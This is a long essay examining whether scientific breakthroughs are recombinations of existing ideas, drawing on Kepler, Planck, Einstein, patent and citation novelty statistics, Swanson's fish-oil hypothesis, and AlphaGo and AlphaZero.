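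Natural selection also seems to have been obvious in hindsight. In *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Thomas Huxley's reaction: "How stupid not to have thought of that". Patel remarks that nobody says this about Newton's *Principia*, which came out almost two centuries before *On the Origin of Species*.

Knowing the ideas that Darwin and Wallace combined didn't help people judge the theory of natural selection. The Linnean Society of London heard their papers in July 1858, and the following May its president, Thomas Bell, reported that the year had brought no striking discoveries. Most biologists came to accept evolution within about 20 years, but until the 1930s many doubted that natural selection was its main cause.

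One of the doubts about natural selection came from a familiar idea. Many naturalists assumed that offspring blend the traits of their parents. If so, an animal with a useful new trait would pass on half of it, its grandchildren would have a quarter, and after ten generations less than a thousandth would remain. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin made an objection of this kind in 1867. His reasoning was sound, but Gregor Mendel's work on peas, which few people had read, had already shown that the assumption was wrong.

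### Kepler's orbits

Johannes Kepler's best-known early idea was a recombination that failed. Six planets were known, with five gaps between them, and there are exactly five Platonic solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and three others whose faces are identical regular polygons). In 1596 he proposed that the solids, nested one inside another, determine the spacing of the planets. In his interview with Patel, the mathematician Terence Tao says the theory was off by about 10%, and that Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any before, to discover the error.

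Kepler then used Brahe's data to work out the path of Mars. The existing ideas he drew on included the Sun-centered system of Copernicus, the ellipse, which Greek mathematicians had studied, and William Gilbert's recent work on magnets, which suggested how a force might act at a distance. One of his models, based on circles, disagreed with Brahe's observations by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the apparent width of the Moon. Kepler trusted the observations and gave up the circle. In his 1609 book, he announced that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

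The first of these laws could certainly be stated before its discovery, because Kepler himself stated it while he still thought it was false. He was already considering the right combination in 1603, about two years before he accepted it, when he wrote to the astronomer David Fabricius that if the path were a perfect ellipse, the answers would all be in Archimedes and Apollonius.

The historians Bernard Goldstein and Giora Hon nevertheless argue that Kepler introduced a revolutionary concept, the orbit. Earlier astronomers explained planetary motion by combining rotating spheres or circles, and a planet's path through space was a by-product. Kepler tried to explain the path itself, as the result of physical forces. Bruce Stephenson's *Kepler's Physical Astronomy* (1987) also gives these forces a central role in the discovery. Their role is an important correction to Tao's summary, in which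 data alone drove Kepler's laws.

Kepler's laws of 1609 count as recombinations under the test used here, since any astronomer of 1600 could have understood "Mars moves in an ellipse". The concept of an orbit is more debatable, because an astronomer of 1600 could have described a planet's path but would have had no reason to think it had a simple shape or a cause of its own. Recombination therefore explains the ellipse better than it explains why Kepler looked for the path's shape and cause.

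In 1618, Kepler found his third law, that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so its year should last 1.524^1.5, or 1.88 Earth years, which matches its observed length. Patel compares Kepler to a language model at high temperature, trying random relationships for decades until one fits a reliable dataset.

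Tao warns that Kepler had only six planets to fit, and that a later formula, associated with the astronomer Johann Bode, fitted the same planets almost as impressively. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's. The formula gives 2.8 for the gap between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers later found the asteroid Ceres at 2.77, and 19.6 for Uranus, which is at about 19.2. But it gives 38.8 for Neptune, which is at about 30, so its success in those two tests on new data was a fluke.

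### Planck's quantum

In 1900 Max Planck was trying to explain how much light a hot body gives off at each frequency. He modeled the walls of a hot oven as tiny oscillators that absorb and emit light. He mainly combined the laws of electromagnetism, Wilhelm Wien's rule for how the spectrum shifts with temperature, and a counting method from Ludwig Boltzmann, whose statistical approach he had long distrusted.

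Boltzmann had related a system's entropy, S, to the number of ways, W, in which its smallest parts can be arranged. In modern notation,

S = k × ln W,

where k is a constant. To count arrangements, Planck divided the total energy into P equal elements of size ε and shared them among N oscillators, which can happen in

W = (N + P − 1)! / ((N − 1)! × P!)

ways. Four elements can go to three oscillators in 15 ways, for instance. This leads to an average energy per oscillator of

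U = ε / (e^(ε/kT) − 1)

at temperature T.

Boltzmann had used energy elements as a temporary device and let their size shrink to zero at the end. If Planck had done the same, every oscillator would have had an average energy of kT. The number of modes of vibration keeps rising with frequency, so the oven would have contained infinite energy. But Wien's rule required the size of an element, ε, to be proportional to the frequency ν, so Planck set ε = hν, where h is a new constant. An oscillator with hν = 10kT then has an average energy of about 1/2,200 of kT, and the total energy is finite.

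New measurements at long wavelengths drove Planck's work because they contradicted the law he had defended. He found a formula that fitted them in October 1900 and derived it from Boltzmann's counting in December. He therefore had an error signal from data, much as Kepler did. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) instead presents the threat of infinite energy as Planck's motive and says that there was no dataset to learn from. Helge Kragh, a historian of physics, points out that the "ultraviolet catastrophe" got its name only in 1911 and was not what drove Planck.

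Historians disagree about when the quantum became a new concept. In *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), Kuhn argued that the oscillators in Planck's 1900 theory could still have any energy, and that Planck used energy elements only for counting. On this reading, Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest introduced real discontinuity around 1906. Other historians, including Martin Klein, gave Planck more credit. Balani and Panda partly agree with Kuhn, saying that Planck at first treated quantization as a formal device.

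If Kuhn is right, Planck's derivation was a recombination, apart from the constant h. The later claim that an oscillator can only have energies of 0, hν, 2hν and so on was not a recombination. It uses old words, but an oscillator in classical physics can swing with any amplitude, so its energy varies continuously. An object that goes from 0 to hν without passing through the energies in between isn't an oscillator in that sense, and physicists needed another 20 years to say what it was. The quantum therefore counts against the claim that recombination is enough.

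Tao has remarked that progress often comes from deleting an assumption. A search could include deletions, and a theory with 1,000 assumptions has only 1,000 single deletions, far fewer than the possible combinations. But after deleting continuity from mechanics, someone still has to invent a replacement for it.

### General relativity

Einstein took eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to develop his theory of gravity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, reconstructs this work from an account by the historian John Norton. Most of the ingredients came from other people:

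| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| Inertial and gravitational mass are equal | Isaac Newton, to one part in 1,000; Loránd Eötvös, to one part in a billion |
| Matter determines the gravitational potential | Siméon Denis Poisson's equation |
| Geometry of curved spaces with any number of dimensions | Bernhard Riemann, 1854 |
| Calculus for such spaces | Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, 1900 |
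| Nothing travels faster than light | Einstein's special relativity, 1905 |
| Space and time form one four-dimensional spacetime | Hermann Minkowski, 1908 |
| Energy, momentum and pressure form one quantity, the stress-energy tensor | Max Laue, 1911 |

Einstein's first addition was the equivalence principle of 1907, under which a uniform gravitational field has the same effects as uniform acceleration. In a closed box, a dropped ball falls to the floor in the same way whether the box is standing on Earth or a rocket is accelerating it through empty space. The principle counts as a recombination because every term in it was already in use in 1906. Newton had proved a related result, that bodies keep the same motions relative to one another if a force accelerates them all equally in the same direction. Einstein's new step was to extend the equivalence to light and the rest of physics.

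General relativity does more than recombine familiar ideas, because it changes the meanings of "gravity", "straight" and "force". In Newton's physics, gravity is a force that pulls a falling apple away from its natural straight path. In general relativity, no force acts on the falling apple, which follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. A mathematician in 1906 could have written down a curved four-dimensional geometry, but no rule yet connected it to the behavior of clocks and falling apples.

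General relativity also provides an example of misjudgment. In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann tried the Riemann curvature tensor and derived a quantity very close to the one in the final equations. They rejected it because they thought it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields. Zahavy explains that their assumption about such fields was wrong. They understood all the parts and had good reason to want the combination to work, but they discarded it for more than two years.

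### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's work to argue that a language model could not have invented general relativity. He borrows three terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Induction generalizes from examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. His argument has three steps:

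1. Induction could not have produced the theory, because there was almost no conflicting data to learn from.
2. Deduction could not have produced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.
3. Einstein must have used abduction, which he did by imagining physical sensations, such as those of a falling man. Language models have no such sensations, so they can't make this "jump".

The strongest step in Zahavy's argument is the first, that an AI trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to gain from a new theory of space and time. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's motion, which differed from Newtonian predictions by 43 arcseconds per century, or about one part in 12 million of the angle Mercury travels in that time. Zahavy argues that the AI might instead have explained this difference by adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan.

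The best reply is that the error signal came from theory instead of data. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) points out that Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity forbids. A system that checked theories against each other would have found this conflict any time after 1905. Zahavy agrees that an AI could find such contradictions, but says that finding one is different from resolving it.

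The history of physics supports him on that point. Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of gravity in 1912 and 1913 that was also consistent with special relativity. Consistency alone could not have ruled it out. It predicted that gravity doesn't bend light, and observations of a solar eclipse in 1919 indicated that it does. But the theory shows that theorists could propose new axioms without Einstein's "jump", by altering existing equations until they fitted the new requirements.

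Zahavy's second step is true but not enough to support his conclusion. The equivalence principle did not follow from earlier premises, but a system can propose a sentence without deducing it. "Acceleration and gravity have the same effects" joins three familiar concepts, and Gwern's loop could in principle generate it from the pair "acceleration" and "gravity". The difficulty is recognizing that this sentence, unlike so many others, is worth eight years of work, which is a problem of judgment and search rather than logic. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) examines Zahavy's question for mathematics and concludes that none of the three kinds of inference explains new content by itself.

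The third step is the weakest. Farmer argues that having a body may be enough to make a discovery without being necessary for it. He describes "identity abduction", which proposes that two apparently different structures are the same and states exactly how they correspond. The clue can come from a diagram or a change of notation. He reports that an AI model, shown a figure about gravitational waves, proposed that the central equations match those used to map dark matter from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer presents this single episode as proof that a model can do this, not as evidence that models do it reliably. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an identity of this kind, and add that Planck's discovery needed no imagined sensations either.

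Zahavy's evidence about Einstein's thinking also depends on Einstein's memory. The 1907 paper simply compares an accelerated frame of reference with a gravitational field, and the story of the falling man comes from a manuscript written more than a decade later. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) finds that Einstein's later accounts repeatedly left out predecessors and made discovery look like a solitary, inward activity. Einstein may well have pictured the falling man in 1907, but it is hard to know how much the picture contributed.

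Balani and Panda also relay an objection from a reader named Zheng-Xin, who noted that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity largely by deduction. Feynman started from quantum field theory and assumed a massless particle that carries gravity. His derivation shows that there is more than one path to the theory, but quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915, and Feynman knew what answer he was aiming for.

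*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tried to test part of the jump directly by giving models tables with a missing set in the middle. In the simplest example, the natural answer without further instructions is a set with one element. The researchers then added constraints that ruled this out, for instance by requiring an operation that changes something in the set but leaves everything outside it the same. The only solution then has three elements, one that stays fixed and two that swap places. The 14 models gave the natural answer only once in 13,300 constrained attempts. On the main set of problems, three commercial models got 159 out of 162 right.

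Language models can therefore abandon a default answer when told it is unacceptable. Shi and colleagues emphasize that they supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide which constraints gravity should satisfy. Zahavy already grants that a model could derive the theory if someone gave it the right assumptions, so the result doesn't refute him. He has since said that he may be wrong and that larger versions of current systems might invent new physics.

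### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who knows how a discovery turned out can pick out the ingredients that mattered. The list for Darwin leaves out nearly everything he read, and the list for Einstein leaves out Ernst Mach's ideas about inertia, which inspired him but which the final theory only partly satisfied. A fair list of the ingredients available in physics in 1906 would have thousands of entries, and nobody at the time could have known which seven to select.

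*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that hindsight can strongly affect tests of AI. The researchers gave a language model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival explanations and asked which one in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. Three pairs came from history, such as Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's ether, and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time with the names disguised, about the same as guessing. Even then, it got relativity right every time, apparently because it recognized the formula. The test used a small model and only five pairs, but it means that a model's success on a famous case may come from memory.

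Training a model only on texts from before a discovery would avoid some of this. But people preserved and digitized the papers that later turned out to matter, so the surviving record would still contain hints.

Famous cases are also chosen for their success, so even if every breakthrough on Thagard's list is a combination, the list doesn't show that combinations tend to produce breakthroughs. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted vortex rings in the ether. He combined a recent theorem about fluids, which showed that such rings would be permanent, with the known fact that atoms come in a few stable kinds. Leading physicists, including Maxwell, took the idea seriously, and research on it continued for about two decades. Its parts were all as familiar as Darwin's, but the theory was wrong, and Haven's books have no chapter on it.

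## Statistics of papers and patents

Lists of famous breakthroughs leave out the failures, but databases of papers and patents contain millions of documents that hardly anyone remembers. Researchers use programs to measure the novelty of these documents. A program might look for unusual pairs of journals in a paper's references, new pairs of categories on a patent, or new words and word pairs in the text. They then check whether the novel documents also did well by another measure, usually how many later documents cite them.

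Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, distinguish new elements from new combinations, both of which such a program can count. A new element is something that was not there before, such as SARS-CoV-2 for scientists in 2019. A new combination joins existing elements, as the first usable computer mouse joined electronics with a trackball. Only the second is recombination, so statistics that count the two separately are the most useful here, but the best-known measure doesn't separate them.

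### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined the references of 17.9 million papers from all fields. If a paper cites an article from each of two journals, it pairs those journals. For every pair, they compared how often it occurred in a year's papers with how often it would occur by chance:

z = (observed − expected) / σ

To find the expected frequency, they had a computer shuffle the citations among papers many times, while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. "Expected" is the average frequency of the pair in the shuffled networks, and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose a pair occurs 150 times in a year, and the shuffled networks contain it 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Then z = 5, so the pair is conventional. If it occurs only 60 times, z = −4, and the pair is atypical.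 In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* but −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi et al. asked two questions about each paper. Was its median z-score in the upper half of all papers? And were at least a tenth of its pairs rarer than chance? They called a paper a hit if its citations over eight years put it in the top 5%. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

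| Median pair | At least a tenth of pairs atypical | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| More conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

The most successful papers tend to add a few unusual pairings to a very conventional base. Only 6.7% of papers did this. The pattern also held in other decades and with other definitions of a hit paper.

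This is what one would expect if good research mostly recombines familiar material, but pairs of journals are a crude measure of ideas. A paper may cite a biology journal because its main idea comes from biology, or just to mention an application. References also depend partly on how researchers choose to present their work. Uzzi et al. themselves point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation with accepted geometry instead of his new calculus. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) asked researchers who had written landmark papers in scientometrics, the statistical study of science, how their ideas had emerged. The study was small and qualitative, but the answers suggest possible problems with measuring creativity from references.

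Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) measured the novelty of papers published in 2001 by looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but less likely to be among the top papers in the first few years. Their success also varied more. A model trained to score papers by their early citations would therefore tend to undervalue new combinations, including some of the best.

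### Surprising contents and surprising contexts

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) distinguished a paper's contents (its keywords) from its contexts (the journals it cites). They studied 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For the patents, they used technology classes in place of keywords and journals.

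A model was trained on the combinations from previous years to predict the next year's. The less probable a combination is under the model, the more surprising it is. The model could tell a real combination of contents from a random one at least 95% of the time. Researchers therefore mostly combine things that are already close together, which supports the idea that they neglect combinations across fields.

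Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely as random papers to be hits, meaning the 10% most cited of their year. Those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. The most surprising patents were about twice as likely to be hits.

A paper was also about 3.5 times as likely to be a hit if its team's previous publications were unusually distant in field from the journal where it appeared. This fits the earlier argument that the neglected combinations are the ones no specialist is in a position to find.

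However, all these papers had passed review, and researchers often don't publish surprising combinations that fail. For example, if they publish one in 100 of the surprising combinations they try, and half of the published ones become hits, only one attempt in 200 produces a hit.

Nobel-winning papers had highly surprising contents but less surprising contexts than average. Shi and Evans think this is because disciplines award prizes and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. Another explanation may be that the most important combinations usually join ideas within a field. The data can't show which explanation is right.

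### New technology codes in patents

The US patent office gives each patent one or more codes that describe the technologies responsible for its novelty. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses these codes to trace invention from 1790 to 2010. Until about 1870, the number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents. After that, new codes became much rarer, but the number of code combinations still grew as fast as the number of patents. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents introduced a new set of codes and 40% reused an existing one.

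At most about 2% of the roughly 8 million patents granted by 2010 introduced a new code, because there are about 161,000 codes and only one patent can be the first to use each. These codes form about 13 billion pairs, so inventors are not running out of combinations. This agrees with Weitzman's view that the supply of potential ideas does not limit growth.

Measured by patent codes, then, nearly all invention is recombination. But some codes are themselves combinations. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of materials that superconduct above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. It also depends on a discovery, because nobody had such a material until 1986. When the patent office creates a code, it reclassifies all the older patents that fit, so the record reflects a later view of which technologies are basic.

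A valuable combination doesn't need to join distant fields. Youn and colleagues mention the patent on recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genetic material from different organisms and helped found the biotechnology industry. Of the patent's 24 codes, 20 belong to the same class.

Some code combinations are also used in patents far more often than others. The share used more than x times falls roughly as x^−2.4. If value followed the same curve, searching eight million times as many combinations would typically make the best find about 760 times as valuable, a far larger gain than under a bell curve. Frequency of use isn't the same as value, but this is evidence that a few combinations are worth far more than the rest.

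Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, found that trying new components and new combinations leads to inventions that are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

Whether unfamiliar combinations give better results than familiar ones depends on Judgment. Suppose the usefulness of familiar combinations has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that of unfamiliar ones has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A perfect judge who picks the best of 100 combinations gets an average usefulness of about 2.5 from the familiar group and 3.3 from the unfamiliar one. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with actual usefulness, both groups give about 1.0, and a worse judge does better with the familiar group. The correlations in the execution study were below 0.4, though imprecise.

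### New terms and new combinations of old terms

Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, provide the most direct evidence on recombination because they count new terms and new combinations separately. They analyzed the titles and abstracts of 75.3 million papers from 1901 to 2023, using earlier publications as a baseline vocabulary. For each paper, they counted the terms and pairs that had never appeared before:

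- **New words**, such as "apoptosis".
- **New noun phrases**, such as "optical coherence tomography".
- **New pairs of words**, such as "carbon" and "nanotube", anywhere in the title or abstract.
- **New pairs of noun phrases**, such as "enzyme" and "superoxide dismutase".

They then compared 584 papers that led to Nobel Prizes with 584 others from the same journals, years and subfields. The table gives the share of papers with at least one new item of each type:

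| | All papers | Nobel papers | Matched papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word | 7% | 22% | 8% |
| New phrase | 25% | 55% | 24% |
| New pair of words | 61% | 67% | 45% |
| New pair of phrases | 65% | 74% | 51% |

About 78% of the Nobel papers introduced no new word, which suggests that people can describe most great discoveries in the existing vocabulary. But new combinations of words are so common that they mean little by themselves. At least 54% of all papers contain a new pair of words but no new word. The average paper has 816 word pairs, so it isn't hard to produce a pair that nobody has used before.

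New terms are less common than new combinations and set the Nobel papers apart more clearly. The Nobel papers were about 2.7 times as likely as the matched papers to introduce a new word, but only about 1.5 times as likely to introduce a new pair of words. Arts and colleagues also tested how well each count could identify the Nobel paper in a random pair of one Nobel and one matched paper. Basic facts such as text length and number of references identified it correctly 71% of the time. Adding the number of new phrases raised this to 76%, and adding the number of new phrase pairs raised it to 74%. The journal-based measures of Uzzi et al. and of Wang, Veugelers and Stephan made no difference, perhaps because they measure contexts, which tend to be unsurprising in Nobel papers.

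The order was reversed for citations. Across 37 million papers published up to 2010, new pairs of phrases predicted citations best. An increase of one standard deviation in new pairs went with about 22 extra citations, compared with five for new phrases and one for new words. The average paper had 29 citations. New phrases automatically create new pairs, so these effects overlap, but both remained when the researchers included all the text measures. The evidence therefore doesn't favor new terms or new combinations alone.

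What counts as a new combination also depends on whether the parts are words or phrases. Mullis's 1986 paper on copying DNA introduced the phrase "polymerase chain reaction", which is a new term if the parts are phrases. If the parts are words, it is a new combination, since "polymerase", "chain" and "reaction" were all in use. Among Nobel papers, 55% introduced a new phrase, but only 22% introduced a new word.

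The new items are usually relevant. Around nine in ten of those in Nobel papers also appear in official documents about the prize, such as the press release or the laureate's lecture. An earlier study of patents, *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies* (Arts, Hou and Gomez, 2021), found that similar text measures identified award-winning inventions better than classification codes did, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on patent codes.

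Newer language models don't necessarily improve these measures. Arts and colleagues also used a language model to represent each paper as a list of numbers, then measured its distance from the most similar recent paper. This distance did not help identify Nobel papers. However, *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that current language models match human judgments of which patents are similar much better than older methods do. A model can therefore measure similarity well without being good at detecting new ideas.

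Another limitation is that Arts and colleagues ignored terms and pairs that appear only once in the collection. This removes typing errors, but it also removes every new combination that nobody took up. Half of the remaining new word pairs appeared in no more than two later papers, while the most reused pair, "electron" and "microscopy", appeared in 674,072.

### Swanson's fish oil hypothesis

The statistics so far describe what people have combined. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that one can also use the literature to find a combination people have missed. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and that it affects how blood vessels react. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood,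 platelets that clump easily and blood vessels that constrict too much. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

The reasoning has the same form as the two-step questions that Abreu and colleagues gave their model. But the answers to those questions follow with certainty, whereas only a trial could show whether fish oil helps, because it might thin the blood too little or have another effect that cancels the benefit.

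In a 1989 trial, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues gave 32 patients with Raynaud's either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and then exposed their hands to cold water. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve. The result is encouraging but weak, because even if fish oil did nothing, at least five of the six patients who stopped having attacks would be in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time.

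In 1988 Swanson used the same method to link magnesium deficiency to migraine. In one trial published in 1996, attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo, but another trial published that year found no benefit.

Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later built a program, Arrowsmith, to help researchers find such links. The field became known as literature-based discovery. Many later systems were tested mainly on whether they could rediscover Swanson's examples, which is a weak test because their developers already knew the answers.

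In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, to represent each word based on the words that appear near it. The program ranked materials by how closely their names were related to "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. When it used only older abstracts, its top choices were about eight times as likely as random unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. This shows that the program could predict what researchers would find promising, but not that the materials would work well.

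Recent systems add a language model that turns the links into research proposals. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* had 100 research group leaders evaluate such proposals. Interest is easier to measure than success, but the execution study found that experts can be excited by ideas that turn out badly. The system considered only concepts that had appeared at least nine times, so it could miss new ones. It also worked with pairs of concepts, although some opportunities need larger combinations.

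### Citations, truth and new concepts

Nearly all of these statistics use citations as a sign of quality, but a citation doesn't mean a paper is right. Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism has more than a thousand citations, most of them critical. Arts and colleagues mention a survey in which 9,000 academics reported that over half of the papers they cited had little influence on their work.

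Citations can also miss the most important ideas, because people stop citing an idea's source once everyone knows the idea. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) used the full text of papers to find such cases and concluded that foundational ideas are "undercited, without being underused". Similarly, Arts and colleagues found that only a small minority of papers that reuse a new term cite the paper that introduced it.

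Text measures avoid some of these problems, but a new word doesn't always express a new concept. Carl Anderson's 1933 paper introduced the word "positron", but its title was "The Positive Electron", which expresses the same idea in two old words. The "resonance graph" was likewise a new name for an old method. Counting words would also miss a change in an old word's meaning, such as the change in "planet" with Copernicus.

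Many new words name things that people found rather than ideas they thought up. "Streptomycin" first appeared in a 1944 paper about an antibiotic that its discoverers had isolated from soil bacteria. Someone could have combined familiar ideas and proposed looking for antibiotics in soil, but no combination of ideas would have revealed which bacteria produced one that worked against tuberculosis.

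## Systems that search with an exact checker

Some of the clearest early superhuman results came from games, because the rules determine who won. Citations provide no such exact check on whether a paper is good. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Google DeepMind built several programs that played Go better than any human. One started by learning from games played by humans, and another learned without any.

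### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo learned from thousands of amateur and professional games (Google DeepMind, 2017). Its policy network first learned to predict human moves, then improved through reinforcement learning in games against itself. Its value network learned to estimate the winner from a position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

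Experts at first thought move 37 of the second game against Lee was a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, told *Wired* magazine that AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Roughly 325 points on the board were empty, so someone choosing a point at random would have been about 30 times more likely to play it.

The search could find such an unlikely move because of how it uses probabilities. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, each simulation follows the moves with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimated value of the positions a move has led to so far, and U is a bonus that favors likely but little-explored moves:

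U ∝ P / (1 + N),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. An untried move with a probability of one in 10,000 gets the same bonus as a move with a probability of 30% that the search has already tried 2,999 times. The probabilities therefore mostly affect how soon the search looks at a move, and Q increasingly decides which move it prefers. The penalty for departing from human data described earlier works differently, because it doesn't shrink as the search continues.

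At the level of named techniques, move 37 was still a familiar move played in an unusual place. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to limit its growth. Go players often used shoulder hits, but usually on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line, which players thought gave the opponent too much territory.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and the rules of the game. A single network gave both the move probabilities and the estimated winner. For each move in its training games, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which usually led to a better choice than the network would have made alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

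After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared the programs' Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
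| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | No | 3,055 |

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points, and that merging the two networks added about another 600. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same basic algorithm as Zero but started with human data and hand-designed features. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. Superhuman play was therefore possible with human data but didn't require it.

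Imitation alone produced a much weaker player. Silver and colleagues trained a network with Zero's design to predict human moves. It predicted those moves better than Zero's own network did, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Zero also rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human play and good play overlap, so a system can arrive at familiar ideas without learning them from people.

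AlphaGo started from human play and moved away from it, while Zero started without it. Neither had to stay close to human play, because game results could correct both programs wherever the search went.

### Concepts from inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, also learned chess without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

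They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero picks a plan, its search also contains worse plans that it rejected. For each concept, the researchers looked for a list of numbers v, as many of them zero as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the chosen plan and a rejected one. Such a v measures something the chosen plan has more of, such as active pieces. With the inequality reversed, it measures something the plan avoids. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

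They then tested whether each concept was useful by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checking whether that version did better on other such positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty test compared 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games with the same number from AlphaZero's. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept as a weighted sum of directions, first from the human games and then from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%.

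This is close to a literal test for recombination, because a concept that the human directions rebuild perfectly is a combination of them. But a concept can pass even if the human directions rebuild it fairly well, as long as AlphaZero's directions rebuild it better. The test also compares games, so it can't detect an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play.

### What the grandmasters learned

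Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

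The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too low. Because gains and losses are whole numbers, this split would produce a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be statistically significant, though less clearly. The study also had no control group, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Answers were counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move.

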